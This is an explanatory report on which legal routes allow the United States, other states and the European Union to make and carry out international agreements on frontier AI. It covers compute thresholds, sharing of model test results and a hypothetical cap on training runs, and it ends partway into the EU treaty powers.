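# Legal authority for international agreements on frontier AI computing power and model information

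## What the agreements would cover and what legal authority means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to discuss agreements about these models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Researchers have drafted treaties that go much further, with duties to report large computations to other governments, test models, or build nothing above a fixed size. Any such agreement needs somebody with the legal power to make it and somebody, often someone else, with the legal power to carry it out.

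### Training runs and how to measure them

A developer produces a model through a computation called a training run. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training data is mostly text cut into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. During the run, computers process the tokens and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the data well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a run measures its size.

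A rule of thumb gives that total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

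How long a run of 10^26 FLOP takes depends on the hardware. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a hundred thousand chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same chips more than nine months, or a million chips about 29 days. To work out the size of a run, an inspector therefore needs to know how long the chips worked on it as well as how many there were.

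A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a legal duty applies. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so the threshold serves as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals and found that most set the threshold low: 10^21 FLOP in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 in one by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 in a paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 in the plan of the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25. Bilge's draft also reserves runs above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and prohibits all runs above 2.5 × 10^25.

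These numbers are proxies, and they become outdated as better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. A threshold that covers the leading models one year may miss equally capable models the next. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the thresholds they propose. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the first and largest stage of training, or also later refinement and even the computation a model uses to answer questions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a ceiling on training compute that the parties raise in steps, and notes that models would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. A government that accepts such a ceiling also has to decide who may later agree to change it.

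### Model information

Figures on computing power show how large a training run was but little about what the model can do. To learn what it can do, governments would need model information, which could include test results, safety reports, incident reports, technical details or access to the model itself. Proposals to share test results most often cover dangerous-capability tests, which are tests of whether a model can, for example, carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, help someone acquire weapons or spread copies of itself.

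Such results are harder to use than a FLOP count. Small changes in the wording of a test question can change a model's score considerably, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, for the view that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer the biology questions may still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. A government that receives a score from abroad would learn little from it without also knowing how the other side ran the test.

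### A sample agreement

The proposals differ too much for a single legal analysis to fit them all. The hypothetical agreement below, which no government has proposed, combines their main elements in three clauses.

- Reporting clause: each party shall report to the other parties every training run on its territory above 10^26 FLOP.
- Sharing clause: each party shall give the other parties the results of dangerous-capability tests on a frontier model before the model's release.
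- Cap clause: no party shall allow a training run on its territory above 10^27 FLOP unless a joint body of the parties has approved it.

The numbers are generous compared with those in the academic drafts, since the cap is 40 times Bilge's prohibition threshold. The clauses also differ greatly in what they require of governments. Reporting requires a government to obtain a few figures and pass them on. Sharing may involve a company's trade secrets, or findings that would help an attacker. The cap requires a government to forbid a private company from doing something otherwise lawful, and to let a body that includes foreign governments decide on exceptions.

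### Capacity, consent and implementing power

A government's "authority" to make an AI agreement can mean three different things, and a government can have any one of them without the others.

Capacity is the power to take on obligations under international law. Every state has it, but an international organisation has only as much as its own rules give it, so the European Union and any future AI agency need separate treatment. Companies, including those that own large data centres, cannot become parties to a treaty.

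Consent concerns a state's internal rules on which person or body may commit it to an agreement and whether a parliament must approve first. National constitutions set these rules, which vary between countries.

Implementing power is the power under national law to make companies do what the agreement requires. Suppose a president signs the cap clause with every constitutionally required approval. The state now owes the other parties a duty to prevent runs above 10^27 FLOP. If no statute lets any official stop such a run, a company may lawfully start one under national law, and the state will then have breached the agreement. Conversely, a government may have the power to demand compute figures from its companies but need its parliament's consent to promise those figures to a foreign state.

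### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for making and carrying out treaties. The encyclopedia article of the same name lists 118 parties as of February 2026, including China and the United Kingdom. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

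Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title and whether it is in one document or several. The Convention applies only to agreements that meet this definition, but under Article 3 an unwritten agreement keeps whatever legal force it would otherwise have. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) An unwritten understanding like this is not a treaty under the Convention, and anyone who wanted to hold either state to it would first have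 to prove what the two presidents meant.

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers may perform every act needed to conclude a treaty by virtue of their office. An ambassador's office only covers adopting the text of a treaty with the country where the ambassador is posted. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document from the competent national authority, unless the states concerned have shown that they intend to do without it. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who have handled much of the AI discussion between their countries, both belong to this last group. Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

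A signature binds a state when the treaty gives it that effect or the negotiating states otherwise intended it to. If they chose ratification instead, the signature closes the negotiation and the state consents later through a separate formal act. States can also exchange letters, but under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this creates a treaty only if they meant it to. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026) records that Britain and Rwanda settled the financing of their 2022 asylum partnership through a British diplomatic note and a Rwandan reply.

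For the sample agreement, ratification would be the prudent choice because the months between signature and ratification give each government time to win its parliament's approval and pass any laws it needs to control its companies. In the meantime, Article 18 requires a state that has signed subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A signatory that rushed to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP before ratifying the cap clause would risk being accused of breaching this duty. The parties could also agree, under Article 25, to apply the reporting clause provisionally before the rest of the treaty takes effect.

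### National law as an excuse

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a state may not rely on its own law to justify a failure to perform. For AI agreements, this is probably the most important rule in the Convention. If a government accepts the cap clause and then finds that its courts will not let it stop a company, it cannot use that as a defence against the other parties. Article 27 also does not solve the government's problem at home, because it governs relations between states and gives officials no new power over companies.

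Article 46 allows one narrow exception. A state can argue that its consent was invalid because it was given in breach of a national rule on the power to make treaties. The argument succeeds only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and according to normal practice.

States rarely meet this test. Somalia argued before the International Court of Justice that its law required parliament to ratify a 2009 memorandum with Kenya, and parliament had rejected it. In 2017 the Court held that the memorandum was binding. The minister who signed it had full powers from the prime minister, and the Court saw no reason to think Kenya knew that his signature might not be enough under Somali law. The Court had found in an earlier case between Cameroon and Nigeria that states have no general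 duty to keep track of one another's constitutional developments.

Article 46 also covers only rules about who may conclude treaties. A missing statute on data centres is a gap in a state's power to implement a treaty, so it falls under Article 27 and does not excuse a failure to comply.

### Telling a treaty from a text that does not bind

Much of this law does not apply if the governments choose a non-binding instrument, which states intentions without creating legal duties. That includes the duty to perform and the Convention's rules on breach and withdrawal. Many such texts are titled "memorandum of understanding", but the title does not make a text non-binding, since the document that bound Somalia was also a memorandum of understanding.

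An international agreement is legally binding only if its participants intended it to be, according to draft conclusions that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, provisionally adopted in 2026. The conclusions, reproduced in Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, add that an express statement that the agreement does not bind is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, had first proposed "sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained to the Commission that its drafting committee added "normally" because other provisions of the same text might contradict the disclaimer. A clause that sends disputes to a tribunal would be one example. If there is no express statement, a reader has to weigh all the evidence together, including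 the circumstances of adoption and what the participants did afterwards.

Drafters who know what they want make this easy. In British practice, for instance, parties to a treaty "agree" and "shall", and the treaty "enters into force". Participants in a memorandum "will" or "intend to", and the text "comes into effect". The reporting clause could take either form:

| Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|
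| Each Party shall notify the other Parties of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. | The participants intend to inform one another of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. |
| This Agreement enters into force on the deposit of the second instrument of ratification. | This memorandum comes into effect on signature and creates no rights or obligations under international law. |

These are habits of drafting, and other countries' habits differ. A single "shall" in an otherwise tentative text proves little.

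Judging by its published wording, the US–China incident channel looks like a political commitment, and neither side would have broken a treaty by leaving it unbuilt. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American version the next round of talks "will occur by November 2026", and in the Chinese version it "will occur in November 2026". The difference is trivial, but treaty negotiators would have fixed one authentic text. Neither passage mentions ratification, entry into force or a way to settle disputes. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

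A document may also be written to be only partly binding. Santalova mentions two maritime security codes, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, that are by their own terms non-binding except for a single provision. Governments might like the sample agreement in this form, with a binding reporting clause and the rest as stated intentions. Forteau thought that one binding provision makes the whole document a treaty, though he has promised to address such exceptions in the Commission's commentary. If he is right, even this modest version would have to go through each state's treaty-making procedure.

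Britain and Rwanda have used both kinds of instrument for the same subject. Under an April 2022 memorandum, Britain was to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The UK Supreme Court ruled the removals unlawful in November 2023, and within three weeks the two governments replaced the memorandum with a binding agreement, according to the PCA's *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* in the later dispute. The new agreement provided for arbitration. Rwanda used it to claim that Britain had failed to meet its obligations, and the tribunal issued its award on 15 May 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *The Republic of Rwanda v the United Kingdom* (2026).

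## How the United States can commit itself

The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US constitutional law than in the Vienna Convention. Under Article II of the Constitution, a treaty is an agreement that the President may ratify only after two thirds of the senators present have consented to it. Most of the United States' binding international agreements are instead executive agreements, which do not go through this vote but are equally binding under international law.

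The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of US law, has drafted a new chapter on international agreements. According to the draft, printed in The ALI Adviser, the United States concluded 60 Article II treaties, which go through the Senate, and 27 executive agreements in its first 50 years under the Constitution. Between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. An executive agreement needs legal authority from a statute, an earlier treaty, the President's own constitutional powers or a mixture of these. These three sources, together with Article II treaties and non-binding instruments, give the United States five ways to commit itself.

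| Route | Who must consent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | New START (2010), on nuclear weapons |
| Agreement under a statute | Majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after signature | SALT I (1972), on nuclear missiles |
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | Nobody further, if the earlier treaty allows for it | Laboratory testing arrangements with the chemical weapons inspectorate |
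| Agreement under the President's own powers | Nobody | Security agreement with Ukraine (2024) |
| Non-binding instrument | Nobody | Nuclear deal with Iran (2015) |

### Treaties through the Senate

The President sends the signed text of an Article II treaty to the Senate, where it needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. The Senate can attach conditions, such as a reservation that changes what the United States accepts or a declaration about the treaty's effect in American courts. The President may decide not to ratify the treaty even after the Senate approves it. The House of Representatives does not vote on the treaty, but it votes on any money or legislation the treaty requires.

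Arms control agreements usually take this route. Finke describes START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their capacity to launch nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI. The Senate approved START by 93 votes to 6, and New START, a later treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26. But the President could carry out much of START by giving orders to the armed forces, because the missiles belonged to the government. Private companies, which the President does not command, carry out most of the largest AI training runs.

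Senate consent does not necessarily give officials any power over those companies. Some treaties are self-executing, meaning courts apply them directly as law. In 1801 the Supreme Court ordered the return of a captured French ship because a new treaty with France required it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) cites the case in an opinion on executive agreements. Other treaties only commit the government to act, and Congress must then pass a statute.

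*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why this distinction matters. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches, with no direct force in American courts. They also held that the President alone could not turn such a promise into domestic law.

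The cap clause in the sample agreement ("no party shall allow a training run...") places its duty on governments, so a judge would probably conclude that it needed a statute before anyone could enforce it against a company. The negotiators could write "no person shall start a training run" instead, but the Senate might well declare the treaty not self-executing. Most lawyers also think that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money without legislation. The cap clause would therefore need approval from the House as well as two thirds of the Senate.

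Congress has wide power to pass such a statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law that had no treaty behind it. A valid treaty can thus support legislation on a subject that the Constitution would otherwise leave to the states. The Court was more cautious in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors had used the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn. The Court left *Missouri v. Holland* standing but threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly indicated that the statute covered local assaults.

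Neither case should be much of an obstacle to a law on frontier training. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a large commercial undertaking with effects across state lines, so Congress could probably regulate it under its power over commerce, with or without a treaty. The main lesson of *Bond* is that the statute should state plainly which private computations it covers. The Bill of Rights applies whichever route the government takes. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let the military try civilian wives of servicemen abroad without a jury, despite an executive agreement with Britain.

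### Agreements that Congress authorises

Congress can supply the authority for an agreement by ordinary statute, which puts the President in the strongest legal position. The standard test of presidential power comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Under that test, the President's authority is at its maximum when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the action, because the President then has the powers of both branches. If Congress has been silent, the President is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and whether the action is lawful depends on the circumstances. A President who acts against the will of Congress has only those powers that Congress cannot restrict.

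The President has the most authority to make an international agreement when a statute authorises it. The Office of Legal Counsel considered the constitutionality of such agreements "firmly established" and concluded that Congress could even authorise the President to change an arms control treaty by executive agreement. The Office's best example is SALT I, the interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers. President Nixon signed it in May 1972 and asked both houses to approve it by joint resolution, and it entered into force that October.

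Some scholars disagree. Laurence Tribe of Harvard argued in 1995 that the treaty clause is exclusive where it applies, so Congress cannot substitute a simple majority in each house for two thirds of the Senate. Past practice also partly supports requiring the Senate's consent. A State Department lawyer noted in 1988 that presidents had sent all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades to the Senate. An AI agreement that resembled START but that Congress approved by statute would therefore have a good legal argument behind it but few direct precedents.

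Congress can authorize an agreement before negotiations, after signature, or at both stages. *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how trade promotion authority used both stages until it expired in 2021. Congress set objectives for trade negotiators and required them to consult it during the talks. In return, it promised a fast vote on the result. A single bill approved the agreement and changed domestic law, and the agreement could not enter into force unless Congress passed that bill. This would be a valuable safeguard for the cap clause, because the United States would not be obliged to other countries to stop training runs before an official had the power to stop them.

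Congress probably cannot order the President to negotiate such an agreement. The Office of Legal Counsel regards statutes that dictate the time, scope or objectives of negotiations as intruding on presidential power. One appeals court refused to enforce a law requiring the Secretary of State to negotiate on sea turtles. Congress can only make the route attractive and set conditions for using it.

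### Nuclear cooperation and the CLOUD Act as models

Two existing statutes show how advance authorisation could work for AI. The older is section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs agreements for civil nuclear trade. US companies may not export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country unless such an agreement is in force. The partner must accept up to nine conditions, depending on the country, including international safeguards, physical security and a promise not to use the material for weapons. The State Department negotiates the text, and the President submits it to Congress for two periods totalling 90 days of continuous session. If the agreement meets all the conditions, it can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If the President has waived a condition, Congress must vote to approve the agreement.

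Congress's power to object to an agreement is limited. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, notes that the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in the 1980s. Until then, many statutes had let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the President's signature. A resolution of disapproval must now become law like any other bill, so a President who wants the agreement can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. To have a real say over an AI agreement, Congress would have to require a vote in favour.

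The CLOUD Act of 2018 is closer to the sharing clause because it deals with information held by private companies. American law had barred US technology companies from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police. The Act lets the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, certify that a country adequately protects privacy and civil liberties and that the proposed agreement meets a detailed list of conditions. The agreement can take effect 180 days after notice to Congress, unless Congress disapproves. The government must review its certification every five years. Once an agreement is in force, companies may answer orders from the partner country without breaking US law. Britain signed the first of these agreements in 2019.

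A statute on AI could borrow from both approaches. Congress might authorise agreements to exchange test results and training figures with other governments, but only with countries that protect trade secrets and model weights (a trained model's parameters). The statute could also remove legal obstacles to disclosure, as the CLOUD Act did, and require companies to supply the figures. The CLOUD Act did not need such a requirement because companies already held the data that foreign police wanted. Congress would also have to decide which countries qualify. Conditions suited to Britain might exclude China, whose training runs the United States would most want to know about.

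### Agreements under an earlier treaty

The President may also make an agreement that an existing treaty allows. In *Wilson v. Girard*, a 1950s case, the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal trials of American soldiers there, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty providing for such agreements. Senators knew about the planned agreement when they voted. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if they had not known.

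This route offers little at present because the Senate has approved no treaty on frontier AI that could support a reporting or cap agreement. It could matter much more later, since compute thresholds become outdated quickly and a treaty that fixed the cap at 10^27 FLOP would need new Senate consent for every change unless it provided for adjustments. The negotiators could include a clause allowing the parties to revise the number by executive agreement, within limits and at stated intervals, and should explain its purpose to the Senate before the vote. Since the 1980s, the Senate has insisted that the executive may not adopt a new interpretation of an arms control treaty without further Senate consent or a statute.

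### The President's own powers

Presidents sometimes conclude binding agreements without any support from Congress. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department had cited only Article II as authority for a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement on American forces in Ecuador, and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. The department cites the President's role as commander-in-chief, which Article II establishes, and a power to "conduct foreign relations", which the article does not mention and the courts have never defined in much detail.

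The Supreme Court has gone furthest in upholding executive agreements in cases about old debts and claims. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. To carry it out, the President cancelled court orders freezing Iranian assets and moved Americans' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. A statute expressly authorised the first step but not the second. The Court upheld both, the second because Presidents had been settling claims by executive agreement since 1799, Congress had never objected, and related statutes suggested that it accepted the practice. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow.

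A President who tried to impose the cap clause alone would have no such history to rely on, because neither branch has a long practice of international ceilings on private computing. An order imposing the cap would also resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills, since it would use a national emergency, rather than a statute, to justify interfering with private industry. *Medellín* further weakens the President's position, because Texas won that case even though the United States had plainly breached a treaty. The government could search for an existing statute to fill the gap, but the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision in *Learning Resources* shows the risk of doing so. Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs* describes that decision as a rare defeat in foreign affairs, of a kind that can happen when a President reads a statute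 aggressively and someone has standing to sue. A company ordered to stop training would have standing to challenge the order.

The reporting clause is easier to defend. Foreign governments and the White House exchange information every day, and a promise to pass on figures the government already holds resembles the agreements on classified information. But the clause also covers "every training run" above the threshold, including those whose developers have told the government nothing.

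An agreement that a U.S. court refuses to enforce may still bind the United States under international law. If the United States objected that it had joined the sample agreement unconstitutionally, the other parties could cite the Vienna Convention, which excuses a state only if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on treaty-making. American lawyers disagree about which agreements need the Senate's approval, so a foreign government could hardly be expected to recognize a violation.

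### Is a cap on training an arms limit?

One statute could prevent the United States from adopting the cap clause on the President's own authority. Section 2573(b) of title 22 of the U.S. Code prohibits action under any Act that would "obligate the United States" to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant manner, except through an Article II treaty or further legislation by Congress. Until Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994, the section covered any reduction or limit.

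The case for applying it to the cap clause begins with the military value of frontier models, which could find flaws in an enemy's networks or plan operations. The cap would prevent the armed forces from obtaining a model larger than it allows, because the clause as drafted covers every run on a party's territory, including one by the Defense Department. Congress also defined arms control broadly. The definitions section of the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter refers to "armaments of all kinds". Some AI proposals strongly resemble arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict training by FLOP thresholds, track AI chips, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence.

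On the other hand, a general-purpose model is not an armament in the ordinary sense of the word. Companies use the same model to write software and answer customers' letters. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Congress listed "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that it deliberately chose the narrower word for section 2573(b). The cap also limits how a model is made and leaves the armed forces free to use any model already available. A President might add that an agreement resting on the Constitution alone is not an action under any "Act", though this reading would leave the prohibition with little effect.

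Whether the statute applies probably depends on whether the cap covers military runs. If it does, the statute very likely applies, because the government would be giving up a capability that its armed forces might want. A cap on civilian runs alone may well fall outside the statute. But a military exemption would be a strange bargain with a rival power, since each side would suspect the other of moving its largest runs to a military data centre.

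Whether section 2573 covers non-binding texts is also disputed. In *More Limits on U.S. Space Systems Unacceptable*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) argued that the section required the Obama administration to submit a proposed code of conduct for space as a treaty, even though the administration planned to make it non-binding. Their argument has some force as policy, since a political promise can change what the armed forces do. But it fits the text poorly, because the section covers action that would "obligate" the United States, and a non-binding instrument does not create an obligation.

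The question may matter less for the cap clause than it first appears, because the government needs a statute anyway to stop private companies from exceeding the cap, and a statute that also approves the agreement would satisfy section 2573(b). The question matters mainly if a President wants to promise the cap before securing the legal power to impose it.

### Non-binding instruments and the Case-Zablocki Act

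A non-binding instrument needs no approval from outside the executive branch. An agency must send the State Department a draft and its legal basis before concluding a binding agreement, but it needs no such clearance for a non-binding text, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, could sign a non-binding memorandum with a foreign counterpart on its own.

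The main legal check is a duty to tell Congress afterwards. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after discovering that presidents had made military base and assistance agreements without its knowledge. The Act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of an executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. It did not cover non-binding political commitments, which the State Department's regulations expressly excluded (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

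Under an amendment passed in December 2022 and in effect since September 2023, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees every international agreement that the government signed or finalised the month before, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each. The same duty covers "qualifying" non-binding instruments, which are those that are likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or that the chair or senior opposition member of either committee requests in writing. The Secretary must publish the texts within 120 days of their taking effect, apart from classified material and a few other exceptions.

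A memorandum with China on reporting training runs would almost certainly qualify, since the State Department's test includes an instrument's importance to relations with another country. The US–China incident channel probably qualifies too. Spoken promises are less certain to qualify, because the Act requires officials to put oral international agreements in writing but has no clear rule for oral non-binding ones. The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly reached on human control of military decisions may be one of these unclear cases.

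The gap is much larger for defence and intelligence. The definition of a qualifying instrument excludes any non-binding text that the government makes or carries out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites scholars who learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements. If an intelligence agency exchanged cyberattack test results with an ally under the sharing clause, Congress might never see the text under the Case Act.

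In its March 2026 study, the Congressional Research Service examined the legal authorities for international agreements that the State Department had published up to October 2025. For binding agreements, the department cited statutes most often and earlier treaties least. Some of the statutes do not mention agreements with other countries. For payments to Canada over flood control on the Columbia River, the department cited an existing treaty together with a law that only provided money. For non-binding instruments, the department always cited Article II alone, using a standard statement that the President represents the nation in foreign affairs and decides how to conduct diplomacy.

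The President probably does not need a statute to ask AI developers to stay voluntarily below a ceiling on computing power. In the 1970s, a federal appeals court upheld the State Department's effort to obtain promises from foreign steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. The President did not need a statute because the promises created no enforceable duty. The executive could not punish an AI developer that refused, unless another law allowed it.

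The Government Accountability Office found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. The department did not expect any of the 311 to need new legislation, which suggests that American diplomats mostly promise what existing law already lets the government deliver. The cap clause would be unusual because it would need new legislation.

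### Flexibility or evasion

Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 non-binding instruments among the 311. Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, thinks they appeal to governments because they can be concluded quickly and usually ended at once. The United States made a similar case to the International Law Commission in 2025, saying it is useful to be able to record shared understandings with few procedural requirements. Political constraints can also lead the government to choose a non-binding instrument. Spring and Dodge quote Ellen Tauscher, then a senior arms control official, explaining why the space code would not be binding: "I can't get anything ratified."

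Critics answer that the procedure serves a purpose. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, argues that non-binding agreements face no real constitutional constraints and only weak statutory ones, and that the resulting policies reverse from one president to the next. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took 20 months of intensive negotiation, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. Nixon objects that reporting a deal to Congress is no substitute for asking for its consent. The reporting may also be getting worse. Hollis accuses the second Trump administration of repeatedly ignoring the Case Act since the audit period ended.

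Courts offer only partial help. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Prevails in Legal Fight Over US-El Salvador Migrant Pact* reports that a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the arrangement under which El Salvador held people deported from the United States, because the organisations suing had not shown that a ruling would remedy their injuries. The Lawfare Institute, which publishes a website on national security law, has had more success with a suit about publication. In March 2026 it asked a court to make the State Department post missing agreements (Wilczynski, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, 2026). On 31 August the court let the claims about specific agreements proceed and dismissed a broader one about future compliance (LAW.co, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, 2026). Even a complete victory would only make the texts public, without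 giving Congress a vote on them.

The case for flexibility is strongest where the subject changes quickly. Testing methods that seem sensible this year may be useless next year, and two governments can revise a memorandum quickly. The case is much weaker for a cap on training runs. A country that holds back its largest runs loses ground if the other side changes its mind, so it will want a promise that lasts beyond the next American election. Even a binding agreement offers limited assurance, since the executive branch claims that the President can withdraw from treaties unilaterally.

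### What individual states may do

Some US states regulate AI developers, so a foreign government frustrated with the federal government might approach California instead. Article I, Section 10 of the Constitution forbids a state to enter into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". The Compact Clause in the same section allows a state to make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents.

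The Supreme Court has not read the consent requirement literally. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it has required consent only for agreements that increase the states' political power at the expense of federal supremacy. A federal court applied similar reasoning in 2020 when the first Trump administration challenged California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. The judge held that the agreement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed consent. Both governments had kept control of their own programmes.

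California could therefore probably sign a memorandum with the UK's AI Security Institute to compare testing methods or exchange safety reports that companies have already published. A binding duty to report every large run to a foreign government would be much riskier without the consent of Congress. California could not agree to the cap clause, because it would give foreign governments a share in decisions about a national industry. States must also give way to federal foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it conflicted with the President's approach in executive agreements with European governments.

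### Matching the clauses to the routes

For the reporting clause, the safest route is an ordinary statute that authorises the agreement in advance and requires companies to supply the figures. Congress could also let the executive adjust the 10^26 FLOP threshold as technology changes. The weakest route is a non-binding memorandum, which the President could lawfully sign immediately. The other side would have no legal claim if the reports stopped, and a company could refuse to provide its figures unless another law required them.

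Congress should also authorize the sharing clause in advance by statute, with conditions on the partner country like those in the CLOUD Act. The weakest option is a non-binding arrangement under intelligence authorities. It might be the quickest way to exchange a dangerous test result with a close ally, and secrecy could sometimes be justified. But it would create no duty to share the next result, and the Case Act would not require anyone to tell Congress about it.

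The cap clause is safest as an Article II treaty with a separate statute to enforce it against companies. This combination satisfies section 2573(b) and avoids Tribe's objection, but it requires 67 votes in a full Senate and a majority in the House. A statute that both approved the agreement and created the enforcement powers would be nearly as secure and probably easier to pass. An executive agreement on the President's authority alone is the weakest route. It might bind the United States internationally from the day it took effect, but a judge could set aside the first order telling a company to stop.

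## What the European Union may agree to and what stays with its member states

The European Union can make international agreements only where its 27 member states have given it the power to do so, a principle known as conferral. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) set out those powers. Foreign negotiators in Brussels must therefore ask which legal route an agreement will take, as they do in Washington, and also who has the power to make it.

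The Court of Justice can annul the Union's decision to conclude an agreement outside its powers. A member state that signs an agreement only the Union may make breaks EU law, but it may still owe the other parties what it promised.

### The power to act and the power to act alone

Lawyers call the Union's power over a subject a competence. *The Enlarged Scope of the EU's Common Commercial Policy* (Rosas, 2019) explains that where a competence is exclusive, member states have in principle no parallel power. Under Article 2(1) TFEU, they may act in such areas only if the Union empowers them or to implement Union acts. Trade policy is an exclusive competence. The internal market, the main legal basis of the AI Act, is a shared competence, so member states may legislate there to the extent that the Union has not.

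Article 216(1) TFEU gives four grounds on which the Union may make an international agreement:

- The treaties provide for it, as they do for trade agreements.
- The agreement is necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives within the Union's policies.
- A binding Union act provides for it.
- The agreement is likely to affect common rules (EU legislation that applies in all member states) or alter their scope.

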